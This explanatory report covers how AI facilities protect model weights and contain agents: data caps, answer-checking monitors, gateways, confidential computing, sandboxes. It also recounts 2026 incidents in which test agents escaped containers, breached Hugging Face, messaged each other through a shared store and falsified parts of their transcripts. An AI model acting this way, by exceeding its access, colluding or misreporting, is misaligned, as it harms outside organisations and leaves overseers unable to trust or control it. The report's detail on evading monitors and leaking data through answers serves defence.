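Text needs very little bandwidth. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use an upper bound of about 17 bits per token, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. At this rate, a cap of 1 megabit per second allows about 59,000 tokens per second, or some 1,200 simultaneous streams of 50 tokens per second. This could be enough for an organisation with several thousand staff, since most users spend much of their time reading and typing.

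Commercial services use far more data to send the same text. A chatbot that shows its answer as it is written may send each token in a separate package, which adds roughly 200 bytes per token, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a design for a data centre gateway. The same cap would support only about a dozen streams in that format. A capped facility therefore needs to send bare tokens across the boundary and have a computer outside package them.

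Compressing answers can let a facility serve more customers under the same cap or set a stricter one. If a facility compressed its answers to a tenth of their size, it could cut the cap to a tenth too, and every time in the table would be ten times longer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used a language model to predict the next token, so that predictable tokens needed very few bits. They reached about 3% of the original size by first asking a model to rewrite the answer more concisely. The receiver needs a copy of the predicting model, but this can be a small model not worth stealing.

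Another method replaces the large model's answer with ten bits. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem and prepares yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a certain step is correct. A large model inside answers them, and the small model revises its work. Of the problems that the small model had failed and the large one could solve, this recovered between 7% and 72%, depending on the benchmark. But much of the gain didn't come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it recovered 19% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% with help. On a harder mathematics competition, it did better alone. The 72% comes from only twelve problems, and the small model recovered 67% of those without help. Ordinary compression seems a much safer basis for a stricter cap than this method.

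A cap on outgoing data cannot by itself protect the weights of a model that serves a mass market, because the service has to send out so much data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that produces 400 million tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, the cluster needs an outgoing link of about 6.8 gigabits per second. A thief who controlled the whole link could copy out the trillion-parameter model in 20 minutes.

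Video is hard to fit within a strict limit on outgoing data, even on a small scale, because one high-definition stream usually takes several megabits per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends physically separating the servers that run a language model from those that assemble text, images and other media for the user. The link between them can then be strictly limited. This protects the language model, but the weights of a model that generates video would still be on the side with the faster outgoing connection.

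A cap on outgoing data does not usefully protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send over a link of 1 megabit per second. A law firm's 10,000-word contract might take a fifth of a second, or around 20 seconds if the thief controlled only 1% of the outgoing data. Algorithmic ideas can be even smaller. A facility has to protect such secrets by controlling who and what can read them.

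### Checking answers by running the model again

An operator can reduce the share of outgoing data that a thief controls by checking that the answers came from the model. A compromised server could hide stolen data in an answer by choosing slightly different words, which a reader would not notice. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues detect this by running the same request on a second, trusted server.

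The method works because most of the randomness in a model's answers can be reproduced. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed. Given the same request, model and seed, a trusted server should pick the same tokens. It can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times as efficient as going token by token, and it only needs to check a random sample.

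The match is not perfect because chips round their calculations slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that rounding could change the outcome for about 2% of tokens, and a careful attacker could hide data in these tokens. The verifier therefore estimates how plausible each token is given the seed and the usual rounding errors. Because this estimate sometimes flagged legitimate tokens, the verifier also checks whether the token ranked near the top of the model's list.

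The researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. To get an upper limit on the leak, they counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and assumed that the attacker could choose freely among them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the theoretical capacity, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, removing 1 terabyte of weights takes more than 200 days instead of about one. The example gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which must mean gigabytes for the arithmetic to work.

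The false alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (one in a hundred), while the main text gives 10⁻² per cent (one in ten thousand). Cankaya and colleagues cite the lower rate. Even the lower rate is a problem at scale, because 250 answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false alarms.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the 2025 paper's detector on sequences of 250 answers, using the obvious rule of raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Warr, who works at Anthropic, was also an author of the 2025 paper. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the detector missed every attack on all four models and raised an alarm on every honest sequence. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the 2025 paper deliberately left open how to combine the results for many tokens,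 but an operator needs some rule for doing so.

Their replacement combines evidence from whole answers. They first measure how often an honest server's answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The monitor then starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each answer, above 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and below 1 if it does not. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The factors are chosen so that an honest server's score does not grow on average, which means the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in the initial measurements, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%.

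The new monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seeds, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seeds could hide much better. On one model, the monitor always caught them at a rate of 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none of them within 250 answers, even at 0.030. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while the requests, model and software resemble those in the initial measurements.

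At 0.030 bits per token, the facility with a cap of 1 megabit per second would leak about 1,800 bits per second. Leaking the trillion-parameter model's weights would take about 140 years uncompressed, or 18 years compressed. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400 tokens, which the facility sends in a seventh of a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also conclude that such rates could slow the theft of weights sufficiently but would not stop small secrets from leaving.

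The method also requires trust in other parts of the facility. The second server has to be free of the attacker, the logs have to be tamper-proof, and the operator's choice of which answers to check has to be unpredictable. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest keeping the second server largely disconnected, which is practical because customers don't have to wait for its results.

The method is much less useful for containing a misaligned model, because it only checks whether the server has run the approved model correctly. If the model hid a message in its answer, the trusted copy would produce the same message and the answer would pass. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not defend against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.

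### A gateway for inspecting the operator

An attacker can also smuggle data out through the way messages are sent, for example by varying their timing. The gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, would remove most of these channels. It is mainly meant to help inspectors verify international agreements on AI, so the suspected adversary is the data centre's operator, a country or company that may be secretly running forbidden work.

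All traffic between the data centre and the outside world would pass through the gateway. The gateway would overwrite each message's surrounding technical fields wherever a sender could hide data in them, and it would release messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. It would also calculate a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that in practice only the same data will produce. The inspector would receive the hashes but not the contents, and could later demand the original data behind any hash. A separate secure facility would then check whether that data matches the work that the operator declared.

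The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters send each side a copy of the light in a fibre, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two values. This prevents either side from using the numbers to send a hidden message.

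Some channels would remain. If the operator could vary the number of messages in each hundredth of a second, they could send about 1,900 bits per second on a fast link, and they could send far more by varying the order. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the number and the order of messages. An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode information in when an answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about 1,000 bits per day.

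The answers are a much larger channel. Cankaya and colleagues apply the result from Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, which works out at roughly 0.1 bits per token, to their cluster of 200,000 chips. In the worst case, with every chip fully used and the attacker in control of all the answers, 40 megabits per second could leave undetected, enough to remove a terabyte of weights in less than three days. Checking reduces the attacker's share to a fraction of a per cent, but with such a large flow that is still a lot of data. A large service that checks its answers therefore remains much more exposed than a small one with a cap on outgoing data.

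Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would be a better solution, because it would leave no near-ties in which to hide data. Cankaya and colleagues report that this already works when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They also cite software released in 2026 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which is meant to give identical results with little overhead. Exact repeatability would suit a facility like RAND's, whose machines and software do not change.

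The gateway is still a design. Its designers have simulated parts of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and they call for specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. The design does not limit hidden messages coming in. The designers also warn that no gateway could reliably stop a data centre from doing secret work inside and sending out only a tiny result.

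The design also depends on the gateway being the only way for data to leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues name radio emissions, power lines and heat as ways around the gateway, but leave the necessary physical monitoring to others.

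## Chips that keep the operator out

Caps and guards protect the edge of a facility, but inside it, the administrators who run a server can normally read everything in its memory, and so can an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. Confidential computing prevents both from reading data by keeping it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read.

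Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run an AI model for customers in this way. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, is an AI security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude models. The paper's design assumes that attackers control every machine and network outside the TEE, and that the model's owner, the customer and the operator do not trust one another.

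### From start-up to the encrypted answer

The program that will run inside the TEE is a generic loader, which takes in a model and a prompt, runs the model and returns the answer. It contains no secrets, so all the parties can read its source code before anyone switches on a server. The model's owner can check that it does not leak weights, and the customer can check that it does not keep copies of prompts.

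Whoever compiles the source code into a finished program could still secretly add code of their own. To guard against this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and they check that the results are identical. The parties still have to trust the compiler and any outside software they all use.

When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of each layer of software, from the lowest-level firmware up to the loader. Any change to a layer changes its hash. This process puts the machine in a known state only if the chip maker designed the measuring hardware correctly and nobody tampered with it on the way to the facility.

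The chip then signs the hashes, which is called attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the manufacturer fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell accelerator, and the key is never exposed to software. An NVIDIA service checks reports from the accelerator and the server's main processor (CPU) against a list of approved values. Anyone who relies on the result trusts NVIDIA and the CPU's maker, Intel or AMD, to keep the keys secret and approve only sound firmware.

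A customer also needs to know that the machine that passed the check is the one receiving the data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected products.

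The weights stay encrypted in storage until the TEE has passed attestation. A key server checks the attestation report and, if it is valid, sends the key to the weights in a form that only this TEE can open.

The location of the key server determines who else could get the weights. A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but the provider, or anyone who took over the model owner's cloud account, could use it to decrypt the weights. The owner can run a key server on its own machines instead, but must then build the server securely and protect the connection to it. A key server inside the TEE avoids both problems, because the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this for SL4 and SL5, although it is hard to build. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key server offline except when someone has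 to load the model. This would suit a facility like RAND's, which could load a model once and run it for months.

With end-to-end encryption, a law firm's software checks the attestation report and then encrypts the contract in its prompt so that only the TEE can read it. Without end-to-end encryption, the provider decrypts the contract, as an ordinary online service does, and can read it before passing it to the TEE. The weights are equally safe in both cases.

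Inside the TEE, the loader decrypts the weights and the prompt, and the model computes on the unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for AI inference at this scale. Because the loader has access to both the weights and users' prompts, a bug in how it reads a prompt could expose them all. The answer leaves the TEE encrypted, and the rest of the server only passes it along.

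### What each party gains

The customer gets privacy from the operator's staff and from intruders in the operator's software. This privacy depends on how well the loader has been audited. A customer who has not read the loader's code, or had someone trustworthy read it, has to trust that the model's owner has not added a way to copy prompts.

The model's owner can use another company's machines without giving that company a copy of the weights. This protects only the copy inside the system. If the developer trained the model outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an unencrypted copy exists or has existed there, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying it. A thief could also take the encrypted file and keep it until somebody steals the key or breaks the encryption.

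The operator can assure the other two parties that it has no access to their secrets, but it must host work that it cannot inspect and that may contain malicious code.

Both the customer and the model's owner would also like proof that the model running is the one that passed its safety tests. Attestation does not automatically provide this, because the report covers the loader but not the weights, which arrive afterwards. Two different models could therefore produce the same report. The loader could calculate a hash of the weights and include it in a signed statement. A customer could then compare that hash with one published by the developer or an outside tester.

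The security firm Eclypsium altered the weights of a running model on an NVIDIA platform, Scripps News reports in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attacker needed access to one of the small processors that help run a server, and certain security settings had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the research contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protection blocks the attack.

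A hash calculated at start-up would not reveal a later change. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, so the TEE has to keep the weights safe from then on. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to check attestation continuously and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

### What current accelerators offer

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing commercially with its Hopper generation of accelerators, which includes the H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that confidential computing on an H100 also requires a CPU with its own TEE, because the accelerator's protection extends the CPU's.

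On Hopper, a customer whose model needed several accelerators had to take over a whole connected group of chips. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links between up to eight chips, and several customers can share a machine, each with its own set of chips. But the operator still controls the switches that connect the chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that customers cannot yet use attestation to verify the switches' control software or routing.

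They also report that Blackwell protects the accelerator's memory with access controls rather than encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this memory as encrypted, but Yin and Wang's measurements are more consistent with unencrypted memory. In their tests, calculations inside the accelerator ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and the delays came from moving data between the CPU and the accelerator.

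| Test on Blackwell chips | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one B200, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | Under 1% |
| Inference on four B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight B200s, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | About 3% |
| Inference on one B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 35–39% |
| Training on eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid) | 10–13% |
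| Inference on B300s, before the researchers' changes (Yin and Wang) | 13–27% |

The range is wide because each instruction the CPU sends to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, so the slowdown depends on how many instructions it sends separately. Asad and Grunseid built a test in which one step of text generation needed about 181 instructions. Protection made the step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single batch.

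Yin and Wang got similar improvements from software. Changing a single setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test, and a short patch recovered up to 92% in some runs. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, and the links between them have to encrypt all of it.

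All four authors work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. Neither paper tests whether the protection can withstand an attack. Still, both papers identify the same cause of the delays, and NVIDIA's own figure of up to 98% of normal speed is consistent with Asad and Grunseid's results. The loss of speed no longer seems a good reason to run inference without this protection, at least for an operator willing to tune the software, which would need to be done only once if the software never changed.

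### Gaps that matter at SL5

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues judge that current commercial accelerators are not secure enough for the most valuable models. Their first objection is that Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to help isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD chip can undo the protection of an NVIDIA one. They call for accelerators that keep their own keys and control access to their own memory, so that the rest of the server cannot override them.

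Current accelerators also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Moving data within memory and sending out results are both normal operations, but an attacker who controls the server might find a sequence of them that carries secrets out.

One of the two remedies Thiergart and colleagues suggest follows Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system. The accelerator controls its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. Chip makers would have to build this in, and new hardware security features take years to develop.

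The other remedy is to merge many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. An organisation can do this without the chip maker's help, but the software is more complicated to write. This seems practical for a facility with a fixed model and code, but a research laboratory would have to repeat the verification every time its approved code changed.

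The draft's remaining objection is that vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks a product should withstand. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that show how much this exclusion matters.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

All three attacks use a small device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices for these two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue then attacked DDR5, a newer type of memory that current servers use. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the device for this attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

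| Attack | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief or limited access to the motherboard | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Direct access to the memory connection | Exposure of secrets on Intel servers, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | The same, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server; signing keys from a protected AMD machine |

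Stealing an attestation key is worse than reading one server's memory, because an attacker can use the key to sign false reports for machines that have no protection. Chuang and colleagues defeated the Intel processor's protection, which let them run AI work on unprotected hardware and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. This result supports Thiergart and colleagues' objection to relying on the CPU.

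The weakness comes partly from a deliberate trade-off. Intel's server TEEs can protect a terabyte of memory, but with weaker encryption than its earlier TEEs for personal computers, which could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption on existing processors.

Intel and AMD both responded that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to that position. However, Intel said an optional feature of its newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD planned no fixes either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and, for the KU Leuven team's findings, its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).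 AMD does sometimes make exceptions, and in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it announced updates against a different physical attack as an extra precaution.

The vendors' position is reasonable if the TEE's owner also guards the building. A remote intruder cannot attach a device to a motherboard, and the protection still works against an administrator who never goes near the machines. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator, who controls physical access. Researchers at KU Leuven mention maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for the attack, and add that it leaves no trace.

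The law firm therefore has to ask who can open the server rack. Intel advises customers to check how well the operator protects its machines, and notes that operators can prove which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors in places known to be secure. Both suggestions reduce the risk of a forged report from an unknown machine, but they require much of the trust in the operator that the TEE was meant to remove.

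For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends a TEE that withstands physical attack, which Intel and AMD do not claim to offer. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the tamper-resistant weight module eighth. The module would protect more directly against physical attack.

### Failures without physical access

Guards and locked racks do not stop attacks that use only software. In 2026, researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could read and change the memory of protected machines on AMD servers. Tom's Hardware writes that the attack, called Fabricked, worked every time and could also forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root attestation secret from an older AMD server chip, also using only software.

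Intel's processors have had problems too. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google claimed that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from protected machines by watching how they use shared parts of the processor. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent this if its programmers follow the company's guidance.

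Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to install security patches promptly. The key server must also stop releasing keys to any loader with a known flaw, or an attacker could run the old version to obtain the weights. If somebody discovered a flaw in the processor's TEE, a facility like Comer and Young's would have to break its rule against updates or keep running with the flaw.

### What attestation leaves out about the model

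Attestation can identify the code and the weights, but it cannot show how the model will behave. A model that behaved well in its safety tests only because it recognised them as tests would still have the correct hash.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) may make the model running inside it harder to monitor. To keep the operator out, the hardware switches off the debugging and measuring tools that engineers normally use to see what a program is doing. Any monitoring of the model's reasoning or internal activity therefore has to be built into the approved software inside the TEE.

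Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can make it harder for a model to steal its own weights. If a model used its software tools to take control of the server around it, it would find only the encrypted weights there, and the key server would not release the key to an unapproved program. This protection depends on the same hardware that guards against human intruders, and a model skilled at finding software flaws might find one in the TEE.

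### Hiding prompts while watching for misuse

End-to-end encryption hides harmful requests as well as confidential ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is useful for customers to be able to confirm that nobody saves, copies or logs their data in a way that allows later access, but a log for investigating misuse has to store data in that way.

Encryption also disables some of the checks at the facility's boundary. A guard cannot read an encrypted answer, so it can check little more than the length. An operator cannot rerun a sample of answers on a second server unless that server also has a TEE and receives the prompts. The cap on outgoing data still works, because it only counts bits.

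The simplest compromise is to let the provider decrypt the prompts while the TEE protects only the weights. Investigators can then read whatever they need. This may be acceptable where the customer and the operator belong to the same government, but a law firm would again have to rely on the provider's promises to keep its prompts confidential.

A better compromise for private customers would be to inspect prompts and answers inside the TEE. The loader could run a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise misuse, which would block a request or send the provider a short alert. Because attestation covers the loader's code, customers could check that only these alerts reach the provider.

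Customers would want to know what the classifier looks for, while the developer would want to hide this from people trying to get past it. The developer could supply the classifier in encrypted form, like the main model, and publish only the code that limits what an alert can contain. If an alert contained only an account number and one of ten categories, the provider would learn very little about a contract. However, a dishonest developer could train the classifier to flag something other than misuse, such as any mention of a competitor.

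This arrangement also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the classifier raises a false alarm, nobody at the provider can read the prompt and clear the customer. If it misses a new kind of misuse, investigators have no record to review. The classifier may also miss a harmful project that a customer has split into many innocent-looking requests, unless the TEE stores some information about each account.

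Sealed records could help with these problems. The TEE would store encrypted copies of prompts and answers for a limited time, and opening one would require an alert and the agreement of two parties, such as the developer and an independent reviewer. Customers would have to accept that copies exist and that a court might order someone to open them. This seems reasonable for a model that could do serious harm, since the alternatives are to let the provider read everything or to leave it unable to investigate. However, anyone who broke the TEE might be able to read the records and switch off the classifier.

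## Containers, virtual machines and network filters

A trusted execution environment protects a program from the machine it runs on. When a model can run its own code, the facility also needs to keep that code from taking over the machine.

### Why an agent needs a boundary inside the facility

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that recognises commands in the text, runs them on a computer and passes the results back to the model. If a law firm asks an agent to find every contract that mentions a certain supplier, the model can write a search program and, if it fails, read the error message, correct the mistake and try again.

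The computer that runs these commands is usually inside the facility, behind the gateway, the guards and the cap on outgoing data. Those protections control what enters and leaves the facility, so they would slow down a theft of the weights, but they would not prevent code already inside from reading another customer's files, altering the weights or switching off a monitor.

The SL5 draft requires software in weight enclaves to be reviewed in advance, but nobody can do that for this code because the model writes it seconds before it runs. The code may do damage because the model made a mistake or is misaligned, because the customer wanted something malicious, or because a document contained hidden instructions. In all these cases, a sandbox limits the damage by running the code in an environment where it can reach only what the task requires. For the law firm's search, that would be copies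 of the contracts and a programming language.

The weights normally stay outside the sandbox, on the accelerators, and only the model's commands run inside it. A developer who reports that a model escaped its sandbox usually means that the model's commands took effect on other machines. The weights need not have moved, and if they haven't, the operator can still stop the model by stopping the inference servers. Programs that the model has already started elsewhere may keep running.

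### What each kind of boundary leaves shared

A container is a set of programs that the operating system limits to their own files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory, disks and other hardware. A program has to make a request to the kernel whenever it opens a file or sends data, and Linux, which most servers use, accepts several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in how the kernel handles any of these might let a program escape its container and take control of the whole server. Operators accept this risk because containers start in a fraction of a second and use little memory, so one server can run hundreds of them.

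A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the simulated computer. To get further, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine among the virtual ones. A hypervisor offers programs far fewer functions than a full kernel does, so it usually has fewer flaws that they can exploit. Lightweight virtual machines, known as micro VMs, leave out most of the simulated devices and start nearly as fast as containers. Virtual machines on one server still share its processor and memory chips.

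Separate physical machines share neither a kernel nor a processor. They cost more, because a machine reserved for one task is idle whenever that task is waiting, and the operator must check or restore the firmware before another customer uses it. They are still connected through the network and the management systems administrators use to control every server.

A network filter determines which connections a program may make. The safest rule is to block everything except a short list of destinations. The list has to be correct, and every service on it has to be secure. If a sandbox can reach a service that has internet access, a flaw in that service can connect the sandbox to the internet without any change to the filter's rules.

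| Boundary | What the two sides still share | What must be free of exploitable faults |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, processor, memory chips | The kernel and the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor, processor, memory chips | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor's own isolation |
| Separate physical machine | Network, management systems, sometimes storage | Those shared systems and the machine's firmware |
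| Network filter | The network and every permitted service | The rules, the filter's software and each permitted service |

An operator can combine all four by running containers inside virtual machines, on servers reserved for untrusted code, behind a filter. The layers help most if they cannot fail together. For example, two filters give little more protection than one if an intruder can reconfigure both with the same stolen password.

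### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in containers, and each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) identifies two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the damage.

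The containers had no direct connection to the internet. When an agent needed a software package, it requested it from an internal store, which could fetch packages from outside. The store was therefore a permitted route out. Many containers used it with the same login, and it contained flaws that nobody had known about.

From 8 July, agents exploited these flaws to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected it to have material related to their tests. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines.

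On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, but the network filter blocked it, and the agent got out through the shared store instead. Ten days later, other agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the server beneath it, then moved into connected systems at OpenAI. This escape was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and shows the risk of sharing a kernel.

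The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR understands that the store was not designed to keep its users apart, so the agents could cooperate without breaking into one another's containers.

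The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The findings may concern different records, but they are hard to reconcile from the published accounts. An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording an agent's actions from outside the sandbox, where the agent's code cannot reach the log.

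METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and let the company redact non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's own report or investigate the damage to its internal systems. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of how it handled the early warnings.

### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's account of those warnings is more credible because it is unflattering. By 26 May, agents in training had used the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

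The agents' activity made the store unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the flaws it had found. It let the evaluations resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had breached its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. There was an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI on 19 July, but staff did not find evidence linking their own agents to the breach until 20 July.

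People outside OpenAI had also noticed an earlier problem. SiliconANGLE reports that agents began editing an outside wiki on 24 May, and that a moderator spotted the traffic in June and started deleting the edits. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on the site. OpenAI later said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, which may be why warnings about the models' behaviour did not reach the people responsible for security quickly enough.

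### Cases at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, according to *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* by the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the test environments were misconfigured and that the cases dated back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

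Meta had a similar case in July, when its model Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during a test, read information and changed a database. 程 also names Google among the companies whose models have caused incidents since the summer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken 19 unauthorised actions online in ten test runs. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had a permitted route out. OpenAI attributes two unauthorised actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and adds that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A network filter cannot enforce limits that the testers have not specified.

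### The training run of 20 September

After the July breach, OpenAI moved all the affected research into micro VMs, blocked outgoing connections at first, and removed the shared store. It then began building two independent layers of network controls, so that a failure in one would not open access to the internet. OpenAI says the cost and the delays to its research were great.

These measures did not prevent another incident on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. The model was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from clues, without internet access. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls on 18 August.

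*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (Diario TI, 2026) also gives less than 15 minutes for detection and about two and a half hours until the manual stop. Both reports rely on an account that OpenAI published on 25 September, so their agreement confirms only what the company reported.

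| Case | Cause as stated | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Misconfiguration | Up to about three months or more |
| OpenAI's evaluations, July | Flaws in a shared service | 11 days from internet access to the alert on 19 July |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Misconfiguration, then a failed shutdown | About 12 minutes |

Wider monitoring probably contributed to the faster detection in September. Before the July breach, OpenAI had not monitored every workload that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The newer system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power.

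An alert is of limited use if nothing stops the agent. The only known result on 20 September was a set of questions to a chatbot, but an agent can do much more in two and a half hours. In July, within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the main message board and exchanged over a thousand messages. Two days before the September run, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The failure at OpenAI is a good argument for those checks.

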